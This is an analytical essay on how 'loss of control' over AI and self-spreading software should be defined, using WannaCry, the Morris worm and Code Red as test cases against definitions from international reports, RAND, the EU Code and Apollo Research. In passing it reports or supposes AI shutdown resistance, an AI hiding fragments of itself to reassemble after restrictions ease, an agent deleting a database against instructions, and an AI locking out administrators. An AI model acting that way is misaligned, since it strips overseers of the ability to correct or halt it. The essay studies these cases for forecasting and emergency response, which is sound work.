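Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale of AI warning levels from 0 to 5, modelled on the methods intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. At Level 1, worrying behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people use, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. They warn that early notice matters because by Level 4 the systems involved may already be in use at scale, and AI can act faster than people can respond.

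Their scale also exposes a weakness in the argument. They class resistance to shutdown, which Palisade Research observed in a controlled experiment, as a sign that loss of control may be approaching, not as loss of control itself. A creator's failure to recall software could likewise be a good warning of a wider loss without being the event a forecaster wants to predict. It would also give many false alarms. Worm authors often keep no means of recall, so the warning would come on the first day of many outbreaks that never become catastrophes. A forecaster could track creators' failures in a separate question and reserve "loss of control" for something rarer.

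### Objections and replies

Someone who writes a worm to do as much damage as possible doesn't want to recall it. It seems odd to say he has lost control of the worm when it is doing what he wanted and he never tried to keep a way to stop it. The wording of both definitions supports this objection. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition refers to "undesired and unintended outcomes", and a program can hardly evade the control of someone who isn't trying to exercise any.

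The usual reply is that control is an ability, and people can lack an ability they don't want. A driver who cuts his own brake lines cannot stop the car, even if he never meant to stop. People also change their minds, as the Morris worm's creator did when he tried to undo its release. If this reply is right, a malicious author lacks control of his worm from the moment he releases it. But "lost" is then slightly misleading, and people who defend the creator view this way can no longer rely on definitions that depend on intent.

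Deliberate release is a harder case for this view. A company that publishes a model's weights knows it cannot get them back. If control means the ability to recall the software, the company loses control of every open-weight model as soon as a stranger downloads a copy. A forecasting question about whether an AI developer will lose control of a model by a given date would then resolve to yes at the next routine open-weight release.

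Some people may accept part of this result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, lists the case where an individual "deliberately unleashes a powerful system" as one way control can be lost, in a passage that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote. But unleashing a dangerous system is narrower than publishing a model, and few people would want every publication to count as a loss of control.

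The other reply is that giving something up differs from losing it. SB 1047 made a similar distinction, since its list of safety incidents included inadvertent release and escape but not deliberate publication. But this reply depends on the creator's intentions, while the reply about the malicious author assumes that intentions don't matter. Anyone who uses both has to explain why intentions excuse the company but not the worm's author.

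It would be better to apply the creator view only to software that spreads or acts without anyone directing each step. A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it, whereas a worm breaks into new machines without anyone's permission. This limit would exclude ordinary open-weight releases but still include a worm whose author meant it to be impossible to recall. It would also include a published model that later began copying itself, which seems right.

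Even with that restriction, somebody has to find out what the creator can do, and malware creators are often unknown or unwilling to talk. WannaCry's creators have never explained the domain check or described any other means they had of stopping the worm. Whoever removed the check from later copies is also hard to question.

By examining a sample, analysts can tell whether the program has an expiry date, accepts commands from a server, or accepts only commands signed with a particular key, but not whether the author still has that key. They can therefore sometimes establish that the program has no recall mechanism, but if it has one, they can rarely confirm that an anonymous author could use it. In doubtful cases, the creator view needs a default assumption, and whether the software counts as out of control depends on which one is chosen.

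The difficulty should be smaller for AI companies, which are identifiable and can demonstrate a shutdown to an auditor. The disclosure that California dropped would have given forecasters some of this evidence, at least for copies a developer still holds. Without it, forecasters depend on what companies choose to publish and what comes out after an incident.

### Who held WannaCry's switch

WannaCry fits the creator view badly because anyone, including the worm's creators, could have registered the domain before Hutchins did. If the people who released the worm had also written the check, they knew from the start what a response from that address would do, which everyone else had to discover. They were therefore better placed than anyone to stop new copies from taking hold throughout the morning of the outbreak.

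On a literal reading of the creator view, WannaCry was under control that morning. Its creators lost control in the early afternoon, when Hutchins bought the domain, which also halted the outbreak. Until then, anyone could have turned on the kill switch by registering the domain. Afterwards the switch was already on, and the creators could no longer have turned it on themselves. They could turn it off only by knocking the sinkhole offline, as unidentified attackers tried to do, whereas Hutchins and his colleagues could have turned it off at any time.

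Whether this result stands depends on what a creator must be able to do.

| Ability required of the creator | Before the registration | After the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Stop newly arrived copies with the kill switch | Yes, by buying the domain | No, because an outsider held it |
| Remove existing copies with the kill switch | No | No |
| Stop new copies with a switch that outsiders cannot take | No, because anyone could buy the domain first | No |

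The puzzle disappears if recall requires removing the software, because the kill switch never removed anything, so the registration did not take that power from the creators. But this test is severe, because a creator who could halt every copy within a minute would still fail it if the inactive files stayed on people's disks.

Requiring a switch that outsiders cannot take over gives a more sensible history of WannaCry. As far as anyone knows, its creators had no such switch, so the worm was beyond their control from its release, and Hutchins halted it as a third party. This requirement also fits the argument from responsibility, because the creators could have built a private switch but left one that the first person to buy its domain could take. The same test would rule out an AI developer's shutdown command if an intruder could seize it. But hardly any switch is safe from everyone. A rival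 gang, a police force with a court order and a national intelligence agency have very different means of taking one over, so a forecasting question that used this test would have to specify which of them the switch must withstand.

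## The view that control is lost only when nobody can stop the software

On the opposite view, a program is out of control only when its creator, its operator, the owners of the machines it runs on, defenders, governments and everyone else lack the means to halt it. A stranger's ability to stop it counts as much as its creator's. People who hold this view would normally say that WannaCry's creators were reckless to release it, but that Marcus Hutchins showed it was still within somebody's control when he registered its kill-switch domain.

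### How the international definition changed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which was guided by more than 100 experts, comes close to stating this view. It defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Among other things, such a system would need to be able to prevent "deployers and other actors" from taking countermeasures. Under this definition, a system that an outsider could easily stop would not be out of control, even if its developer could not stop it.

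The wording has changed over three editions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described scenarios in which "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even when they are clearly causing harm. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), introduced the phrases "outside of anyone's control" and "with no clear path to regaining control". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) used almost the same words, with "human control" in place of "anyone's control". In its main text, the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* replaced "no clear path" with the test of how costly it would be to regain control, but it kept the phrase in its glossary, which suggests that the drafters saw no conflict between the two.

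The two definitions can conflict. Whether there is a clear path depends partly on what people know, so a worm with an undiscovered flaw could meet the 2025 definition until somebody finds the flaw. The 2026 definition seems to depend more on what a halt would take, whether or not anyone has worked out how to do it. A worm that anyone could halt for the price of a domain name would not meet it. The 2026 definition also covers a case that the 2025 one left doubtful, in which a government could stop a system only by cutting off a continent's electricity. The government would have a clear path to regaining control, but an extremely costly one.

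### Costly, impossible, contained

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a plan for responding to escaped AI systems on the 2026 definition. He separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. A response plan is useful only in the first kind of case. The second kind requires preparation, such as fitting power plants with physical shutoffs that no software can override. Enough preparation could turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one. Whether anybody can stop a system therefore depends on the safeguards people have prepared as well as on the system itself.

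He divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. They respond with increasingly severe measures, keeping each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental case, control fails for structural reasons, for instance because many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them. For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash.

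Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes by the response they justify. Class 0 incidents require only measures at a single data centre. Class 1 incidents justify significant restrictions on infrastructure, such as cutting network connections or shutting down cloud regions. Class 2 incidents justify an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Such a shutdown would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

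He also distinguishes containment from what he calls threat neutralization. Containment stops a system from operating freely by cutting it off from the computers, networks and power it needs, though the system may survive. Neutralization removes the remaining threat, and it has to happen before anyone lifts the restrictions, or the danger will be almost as great as before. In one of his examples, an AI system hides pieces of itself on people's home devices, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when the restrictions ease. The only sure remedy he offers is to leave some or all of the restrictions in place indefinitely.

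Worms raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Registering WannaCry's domain contained the original version without removing it, so keeping the domain registered for years was much like leaving the restrictions in place. Gruetzemacher also considers it essential that a circuit breaker disconnect the system if the breaker itself fails. WannaCry's switch lacked this property, because the worm encrypted files when it could not reach the domain.

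### Definitions that refer to humans in general

Other definitions don't name a responsible party, but they don't clearly require everybody to be powerless either. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines these incidents as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists several other sources that define loss of control in terms of human control or oversight.

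The European Union's non-binding Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other developers have signed, defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct ...". The definition, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists possible sources of the risk, including self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk that the companies it covers must assess and mitigate.

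Both definitions are broader than SB 53's, which names the developer and the user, but they set a lower bar for loss of control than the international report does. Under the RAND definition, control is lost while oversight is failing, even if a stranger later finds a way to halt the system. This suits a study of emergency response, since responders need a word for the period before they succeed. In the EU definition, "humans" might mean everybody, or only the people who already had the ability. Because the ability must be reliable, a halt that depends on a lucky discovery may not count.

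### Why anybody's ability might be enough

The main argument for this view concerns the people at risk. A hospital with vulnerable computers is much safer from a worm that a stranger can stop than from one that nobody can, and it makes no difference to the hospital whether the person who stops the worm wrote it. The creators of the two worms may be equally careless if neither can recall their own. But if "out of control" is supposed to describe a danger to the world, the term should distinguish between the two worms.

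*Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers some support for taking the hospital's perspective. It notes that people usually discuss losing control of the AI itself, rather than of what humanity ultimately cares about, such as a reliable food supply. The same point also limits the argument, because hospitals lost the use of their files while WannaCry's domain was still for sale, and the existence of a way to stop it did not protect them. Later victims were protected because somebody registered the domain.

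A second argument is that much ordinary software can't be recalled by its maker. Microsoft could publish a patch for the flaw that Code Red used, but it couldn't make owners install the patch. Published model weights can't be fully recalled either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, hosting sites can remove the files, which deters casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere. If software were under control only when its maker could recall it, much harmless software would be out of control.

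The view that anybody's ability to stop the software counts avoids this result without the special exception that the creator view needed for open-weight models. Whoever runs a downloaded model can turn it off. This is a reason to count the people who run the software, who plainly have some control over it, but it doesn't show that a passer-by who happens to find a flaw has control in the same sense. For that, the view depends on the argument about the hospital.

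### A stop that nobody has found yet

Often nobody knows that a program can be stopped until somebody stops it. There is no record of any defender knowing at noon on 12 May 2017 that registering a domain would halt WannaCry, though anyone could have registered it. If control is lost only when nobody can stop the software, WannaCry was never out of control, but nobody could have confirmed that until the afternoon. Any worm spreading today might also contain a flaw that an analyst will find next week. Failed attempts to stop a worm, however many, cannot prove that it is unstoppable, so a forecasting question that used this definition could almost never resolve to yes with confidence.

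One reply is that software can be stoppable before anyone knows it is, just as a door can be unlocked before anyone tries the handle. This is coherent, but it doesn't help a hospital manager who must decide whether to disconnect the network before anyone knows if the software can be stopped.

A better reply counts only what somebody could do on purpose with what they know at the time. Anyone can turn the dial of a safe, but only someone who knows the combination can open it on purpose. On this reading, WannaCry was out of control in the morning and back under control in the afternoon. The 2025 phrase "no clear path" fits this reading well, but the 2026 test of cost fits only if the cost includes finding a way to stop the software.

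If a way to stop the software counts only when it is known, the definition must also specify whose knowledge counts. The people who wrote WannaCry may have known all along that registering the domain would stop the worm. If their knowledge counts, somebody could deliberately have stopped it throughout the morning, and control was never lost. If their knowledge doesn't count, the view excludes some people who could have stopped the worm, although it is meant to include anyone who could.

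How hard the stop is to find also matters. WannaCry's was easy to find because, as soon as anyone ran the malware, it revealed the web address that could be used to stop it. Analysts might study a worm that obeys only cryptographically signed orders for years without finding a way to stop it. It would be reasonable to say that a worm is not yet beyond everyone's control while competent analysts have barely looked at it, and to become more confident that it is beyond control as their attempts fail. This standard doesn't provide certainty, but forecasters can use it if they agree in advance how long analysts must search.

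### Stops in hostile hands

On this view, software is under control as long as anyone can stop it, including criminals and hostile governments. If a gang can order every machine in its botnet to delete the malware, the botnet is not out of control, even while the gang uses it to attack hospitals.

Defenders of the view can reply that this is misuse, which is a separate danger and should have its own name. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use separately and notes that AI could have catastrophic consequences without any loss of control. The distinction matters in practice because police can arrest a gang or seize its command server, but they have no one to arrest when nobody controls the program.

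The reply also covers a case in the 2025 edition, in which someone instructs a capable AI system to resist interference and ignore later requests. This is misuse while he can still reverse the instruction. Control is lost once the system ignores him as well and nobody else can stop it, even though he gave up control deliberately. This view therefore avoids a question that troubles the creator view, which is whether giving something away counts as losing it.

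But the reply undermines the argument about the hospital, which benefits very little if the people who can stop the software are the ones attacking it. Defenders of the view could count only people who are willing to stop the software. Whether software counts as under control would then better reflect how dangerous it is, but forecasters would have to judge the intentions of people who are often anonymous. It seems cleaner to count everyone who can stop the software and ask separately whether they are likely to do so. Defenders would then have to admit that software can be under control and still be extremely dangerous.

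### How high the bar is

Few worms would count as out of control if halting them is enough to regain control. Even when a worm had no kill switch, owners could usually patch or disconnect their machines. A forecaster could correctly predict that no self-spreading program would escape everyone's control, even during a long series of outbreaks as damaging as WannaCry, and would learn little from being right.

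For some purposes a high bar is appropriate. Gruetzemacher adopts the 2026 definition because it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. A finding that software is out of control might justify cutting off power to whole countries, so it shouldn't apply to every serious worm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail is technically a case of lost control. A question with a bar low enough to count such cases would resolve to yes almost at once.

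How strict this standard is depends on what "extremely costly" means, which even Gruetzemacher's taxonomy leaves unclear. His Class 0 includes events that developers can trivially stop without outside help, yet he says regaining control can be extremely costly in every class. He also describes a condition below loss of control, "sub-LOC", in which a straightforward path to full control remains. A worm that anyone can halt by buying a domain seems to fit this description.

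Far more software also counts as out of control if regaining control means removing it. The 2025 edition compares loss of control to computer viruses, which have long spread "near-irreversibly" without causing the Internet to collapse. The interim report used the same comparison to show that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic. The comparison treats quite ordinary malware as similar to an irreversible loss of control. Whether Conficker counts as out of control depends on whether regaining control requires removal, since defenders blocked its author at a cost they could bear but never cleaned all the machines.

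### WannaCry before and after the registration

All of these definitions were written for AI, so they apply to WannaCry only by analogy. They differ most on whether it was out of control on the morning of the outbreak.

| Definition | Before the registration | After it, for original copies that could reach the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 international report: no clear path to regaining control | Lost, if the path has to be known | Regained |
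| 2026 international report: regaining control extremely costly or impossible | Not lost, because registration cost $10.69 | Not lost |
| RAND: human oversight fails to adequately constrain the system | Lost | Largely regained |
| EU Code: humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the system | Lost, unless the authors' possible knowledge of the switch counts | Doubtful, because the halt depended on one domain |

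The 2026 wording is the plainest version of the view that software is under control as long as anybody is able to stop it. On this view, Hutchins did not restore control by registering the domain, because control had never been lost. On the literal creator view, by contrast, the creators lost their switch when he registered it. If a way to stop the software counts only once somebody knows about it, Hutchins did restore control that afternoon.

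People had edited some copies of WannaCry to ignore the kill-switch check. No outsider could halt all of these copies at once, though owners could still patch and clean their own machines. Of all the WannaCry variants, these came closest to being beyond anyone's control, even though the ones that Sophos ran could not encrypt files.

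## The view that control is relative to a party and comes in degrees

A third view holds that control always belongs to some person or group and can be partial. Unlike the creator view and the view that anybody's ability is enough, it gives no single answer to whether WannaCry was under control. On the evening of 12 May 2017, WannaCry's creators had no known means of restarting the original version while Marcus Hutchins's kill-switch domain stayed up. Hutchins could keep most new copies from doing harm, and the manager of a factory network that could not reach the domain could only patch or unplug machines. All of this was true at once, so asking whether the worm was under control requires saying whose control is meant.

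### Control as setting and reaching goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell set out the fullest basis for this view. They define a party as in control if it can set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. This definition excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that depend on luck, such as winning an honest lottery.

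Chin and colleagues list four things a party needs to have control. It must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It needs a working control loop, in which it keeps sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever conditions it meets, which Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics, called requisite variety. A heater that can cope with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it. Finally, if the party works through other people or systems, their goals must fit its own well enough that they don't undo its work. When any of these fails, the party loses at least some control.

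On this account, Hutchins's control over WannaCry began only after he bought the domain that halted it. He was not yet trying to halt the worm when he bought the domain, so the halt was at first an accident. Once he understood what the domain did, he could make keeping it online his goal. The sinkhole let his firm see what infected machines were doing, and the firm had enough capacity, with help, to withstand attacks on the sinkhole. His control was weaker on networks where other defenders blocked the domain, because blocking it undid the halt there.

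Capacity that a party will never use does not count as control either. Chin and colleagues' example is a heater that could warm the room but is set never to run at full power. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a similar case in which a company knows it should take an AI system offline but won't, because its revenue or operations depend on the system. Under the simplest forms of the creator view and the anybody view, that system would count as controllable.

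To show that control is relative, Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery driver who takes his truck across the state line and steals the parcels. The company has lost control of its deliveries even though the driver is in control. Control also exists at different levels. The Titanic's crew could have lost control of four flooded compartments and still brought the ship to New York, but the flooding of a fifth sank it. A hospital that loses one ward's computers to a worm but goes on treating patients has lost control at one level and kept it at a more important one.

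People can also lose control too gradually for anyone to identify when it happened. *Signals in the Noise* describes a pattern, drawn from expert interviews, in which people check an AI agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Anyone who treats control as a yes-or-no matter would have to choose a fairly arbitrary day in that process as the day it was lost.

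### Apollo Research's three degrees

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has proposed a scale for such differences. For *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, the full report that *The Loss of Control Playbook* summarises, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works on AI risk. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of lost control from governance documents, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate an economic cost.

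The scale's two dimensions are severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both keeping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, without standing the fallen ones back up. By that standard, the files WannaCry had already encrypted would add to its severity but not its persistence.

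| Degree | Meaning | Estimated cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can easily contain | Below about $1.4 billion | A coding agent wipes a company's database after an instruction to change nothing |
| Bounded loss | Great harm that is difficult but possible to contain | Between the two thresholds | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, and recovery is slow |
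| Strict loss | Maximal and permanent harm | About $550 trillion | Human extinction |

The lower threshold comes from a 2011 risk assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so they could have chosen a much lower threshold. They found no established monetary value for an existential catastrophe, and they describe the upper threshold as illustrative. They also say that none of the boundaries is exact.

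Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded loss and the other four, all extinctions, were strict loss. Because none was a deviation, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" should not cover deviations, or therefore the AI incidents known when they wrote. The scenarios are weak evidence of what the term should mean, because they came from works on the risks of future AI, whose writers have little reason to describe a $10 million accident in detail.

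A larger problem with applying the scale to worms is that it doesn't measure persistence separately from severity. Stix and colleagues had too little information to do so, and used the same dollar figure for both. The 12 scenarios therefore fall along a diagonal by construction, and the graph can't show a case that was severe but easy to interrupt. WannaCry was roughly such a case, since registering one cheap domain halted the original version. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises bounded loss as high severity with low persistence. That would suit WannaCry better, but it doesn't match Apollo's own description of bounded loss as difficult to contain.

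Even WannaCry's severity is hard to determine. For the total cost to reach $1.4 billion, the average cost per disrupted computer would have to be $7,000 at the low estimate of 200,000 computers, or $700 at the high estimate of 2 million.

Cost also can't show whether anyone lost control, since a worm that its operator still controls can be just as destructive. Stix and colleagues avoid this difficulty by first applying existing definitions of loss of control and then ranking only the scenarios that meet them.

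### A profile for any incident

The four questions below are original to this reference. The first comes from the point that control belongs to a party. The second and third split persistence into time and reach, and the fourth comes from the requirement that control be reliable. Severity has a separate record because it doesn't measure control.

For WannaCry, "stop" here means keeping newly arrived copies from encrypting files and spreading.

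| Question | WannaCry |
|---|---|
| Who could stop it? | Anyone who registered the domain first; after the registration, whoever ran the domain and its servers |
| How long did that take? | At least six and a half hours to the registration, and about three more before Hutchins understood its effect |
| What share of copies did it reach? | Nearly all new copies that could reach the domain on 12 May; none already past the check, and none edited to ignore it |
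| What upkeep does it need? | Somebody must keep the domain registered and responding for as long as original copies circulate |

Nobody has measured the share precisely, and it changed as edited copies spread, so a profile needs a date as well as a party.

The profile is also the best argument for this view. People who hold the creator view look only at whether the first answer includes the creator, and people who hold the anybody view look only at whether it names anyone. Both groups would classify WannaCry the same way as a worm that an outsider halted in ten minutes, on every machine, with no upkeep. Those two outbreaks would be very different for a hospital, and for officials choosing among graded responses such as Gruetzemacher's three classes.

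### Two objections

A forecaster can fairly object that a question about lost control has to resolve to yes or no, so a profile such as "partly, for Hutchins, from the early evening" can't answer it.

Chin and colleagues treat control as a yes-or-no question, rather than a matter of degree, once somebody has fixed a goal and a system for reaching it. Suppose the goal on the morning of 13 May was to keep original copies of WannaCry that could reach the domain from encrypting new machines. The answer is yes, because the sinkhole did that reliably, but it would be no if the goal was to clear WannaCry from every infected computer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* reaches a similar result from safety engineering. Safeguards can weaken for years while people grow complacent, but control is lost when the system leaves its stated safety limits.

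The reply works, but it leaves whoever writes the question with the hard part, which is deciding what counts as "plausible" and "reliable". Chin and colleagues deliberately don't define either term because both depend on context. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the goal and still disagree about whether a single domain under attack was a reliable way to reach it. They need to agree on a cut-off beforehand, but that is no reason to deny that control comes in degrees, since people can ask whether tomorrow will be warmer than 30°C even though temperature is continuous.

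The other objection, which is more damaging, is that anyone who sets a cut-off for stopping a program has to specify who must fail to stop it. Requiring that the developer fail to halt most copies within a week amounts to adopting the creator view, while requiring that nobody succeed in doing so amounts to adopting the anybody view. A cut-off based on damage doesn't need to name a party, but it no longer measures control. The view that control is relative therefore seems to postpone the original dispute without resolving it.

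Its defenders can answer that the choice of party should depend on why someone is asking. An inquiry into a careless release should look at the creator, while a hospital deciding whether to disconnect its network should consider everyone likely to act in time. Before reviewing 19 studies of AI systems, Uuk and colleagues state that they take the developer's perspective and that control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Readers who care about a different party can therefore see that the conclusions may not apply to that party.

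This is a good defence of naming the party, but it leaves the view with no way to choose one. The view works better as a way of recording what happened than as a third verdict alongside the other two. A forecaster can fill in the profile without settling the dispute, but can't use it to resolve a question until somebody has chosen a party.

### Where the views part

The views differ on how to treat an outbreak that ends without anyone stopping it. A worm may fade because it runs out of vulnerable machines, or because owners replace old computers for other reasons. On the creator view this is not control, since the creator did nothing. People who hold the anybody view could say the same, but if they judge control by the cost of regaining it, they might argue that waiting regained it at little cost. Chin and colleagues' definition excludes such an end for the same reason it excludes the sunrise.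 On Apollo's scale, however, an outbreak that ends early does less damage and so ranks lower, whatever the cause.

An outsider's lucky halt counts as control on the anybody view but not on the creator view. For Chin and colleagues, a lucky result is not enough. Somebody must be able to make the halt a goal and reliably achieve or maintain it, as Hutchins could once he understood the domain.

The remaining disagreement is about a creator who would stop the software but doesn't know there is a problem. An AI company might have a working shutdown command that it would use at once, but not have noticed that its agents are breaking into other people's computers. If control is the ability to stop the software, the company never lost it, on either the creator view or the anybody view. On Chin and colleagues' account, the company is not in control, because it cannot sense what it needs to act on.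 They compare this kind of failure to that of a truck driver who can't see the road because of low sun, even though his brakes may work.

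## Worms with no recall: what ended their spread

A worm's spread can end without anybody stopping it. The worm may infect nearly every machine it can reach, which is called saturation, or it may hit a limit that its author wrote into the code. In other outbreaks, people stop the spread by protecting their own machines one at a time or by acting together. A useful test for telling these cases apart is whether new infections would have continued if nobody had acted. Even when people stop a spread, copies can remain, as with Conficker, which defenders contained but never eradicated.

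Whether an outbreak that simply ends was ever under control depends on which of the three views of control one takes. As far as anyone knows, the creators of the Morris worm, Code Red, Slammer and NotPetya had no way to recall them. Stuxnet's creators, by contrast, set limits on it before they released it.

### The Morris worm: instructions that came too late

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. It ran on only two kinds of computer, both using Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It got in through flaws in the mail program sendmail and in fingerd, a service that gives out information about a machine's users. It also guessed passwords and exploited machines that trusted one another. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, describes his aim as exposing weak security with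 a worm that would spread widely but use little computing time.

That plan required keeping the number of copies on each machine low. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes the mechanism meant to do this. Each copy checked for another on the same machine, and if it found one, the two randomly selected which of them would quit. But that copy kept running until it was well into a long round of password guessing, and on a busy machine the two copies could fail to make contact. One copy in seven skipped the check and never quit.

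Morris added this exception because he feared that administrators would fake the presence of a copy to keep the real worm out. Without the exception, a dummy program might have worked as a local kill switch, so he was guarding against a halt by outsiders. He badly underestimated how often copies would arrive at the same machine. Spafford mentions a computer in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, about 32 copies would have been permanent.

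Morris also counted on routine shutdowns, which happened every week or two, to clear away copies. At the University of Utah, an administrator shut down an infected machine at 22:49. According to Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* (1989), the machine had an average of 37 processes running or waiting to run by 23:21, although the administrator was killing copies continuously. Spafford puts the normal evening figure for a gateway machine below 10.

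Spafford found nothing in the code that could halt the spread. The closest thing to a way for the worm to contact its author was a routine meant to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley about once every 15 infections. A programming mistake kept it from sending anything, and even a working version could only have shown where copies were, not carried orders to them.

In the early hours of 3 November, Morris telephoned two friends at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth and Paul Graham. Sudduth told the student newspaper that Morris asked him to send out instructions because the worm had disabled Morris's own computer (Sunder, 1988, *Harvard Had First Chance To Stop Damaging 'Virus'*). At 3:34 Eastern time, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning with three steps to keep the worm out: repair fingerd or turn it off, rebuild sendmail without its debugging option, and turn off a service that runs commands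 sent from other machines.

Sudduth also told the newspaper that he had sent the message only to Harvard users. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), an account by two members of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, includes a routing record showing that the message also went to a national mailing list. It left Harvard through a computer at Brown University and then got stuck at a mail relay. Eichin and Rochlis put the delays at 20 hours and then another 6, but the time stamps they print span about 50 hours, from early Thursday to early Saturday. The longer figure fits their recollection that they first saw the message on Saturday afternoon. Spafford attributes the delay to the load on the network and its machines, so the worm slowed the instructions for stopping it.

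A prompt warning would have helped, but mainly against the fingerd attack. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a repair for sendmail less than two and a half hours after Sudduth's posting, so the delay mattered little for that flaw. A Berkeley researcher worked out the fingerd flaw at about 8:00 on Thursday morning, but his colleagues didn't read his message for more than 12 hours. That afternoon, staff at Purdue University found that machines with a repaired sendmail had caught the worm again. Descriptions of the fingerd attack began to circulate only in the evening, some 16 hours after Sudduth had posted the remedy.

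Even if the message had arrived at once, Morris could not have recalled the worm, because each administrator would still have had to carry out his instructions.

Others stopped the worm without its author's help. Along with the sendmail repair, Bostic suggested renaming the programs that turn source code into a running program. The worm needed those programs to assemble itself on each new machine, so renaming them blocked it regardless of which flaw it exploited. On Thursday evening, the Purdue staff confirmed that creating a directory named "sh" in the folder for temporary files also kept the worm out. People had to apply either remedy on each machine separately, and they shared both across the country by email.

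Other sites protected themselves by disconnecting, which also cut them off from the remedies. The Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military and research networks for nearly a day. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning took almost 13 hours to reach the University of Maryland.

Experts who met in Baltimore on 8 November gave almost all the credit for stopping the worm quickly to an informal group of Unix specialists who knew one another. By then traffic was close to normal, although monitors recorded stray infection attempts until early December.

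Nobody counted the infected machines, so it is hard to say how close the worm came to saturation. The familiar figure of 6,000 came from a guess. Eichin and Rochlis recall that MIT staff told a television crew that perhaps 10% of the university's 2,000 machines had the worm, and reporters applied the same share to the whole Internet, which then had about 60,000 machines. Spafford's estimate is under 5%, or fewer than 3,000. But the reinfections at Utah and Purdue show that the worm kept returning to machines that people had cleaned or only partly repaired. It would have kept doing so if nobody had closed the holes, so the spread ended because people stopped it, mostly through local defence with some informal coordination.

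### Dates in the code: Code Red and Stuxnet

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC on 19 July 2001 because of a date rule in its code. Growth had already begun to slow, but Moore and colleagues judge that the worm would have infected more servers without this rule. Their measurements support this, since most of the infected machines that became inactive that day did so in the last hour before midnight.

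The second outbreak, on 1 August, peaked in the early afternoon, when the worm reached nearly 30,000 new machines in a single hour. It slowed after 17:00 as vulnerable servers became scarce. That scarcity was the main reason the worm stopped growing in August, whereas a limit in its code had stopped its growth in July, about two weeks earlier.

Local defence did little in between. Starting on 24 July, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen July victims each day. In the last week of July the number with the patch rose by an average of only 1.5% a day, despite heavy news coverage and predictions that the worm would return on 1 August. After it returned, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%. By 14 August owners had patched about 66% of the British victims and 60% of the American ones, but only 13% of those in China.

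The date rule paused the worm's spread, but the worm's author meant it to start the attack on the White House website. An outsider, the White House webmaster, foiled that attack by moving the site to a different numeric address after a warning, according to SpaceDaily. He probably had time to do this because analysts at the firm eEye had already taken apart an earlier, slower version of the worm that followed the same schedule.

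This makes it hard to say that the author had much control. Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires a party to be able to change its goals as circumstances change, so they would presumably say that he lacked it once the site had moved. Without a command server, he could not send his copies the new address and could rely only on a decision he had made before the release.

Stuxnet's creators seem to have thought harder about limits. The worm, discovered in June 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. It was programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, and to delete its files from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers.

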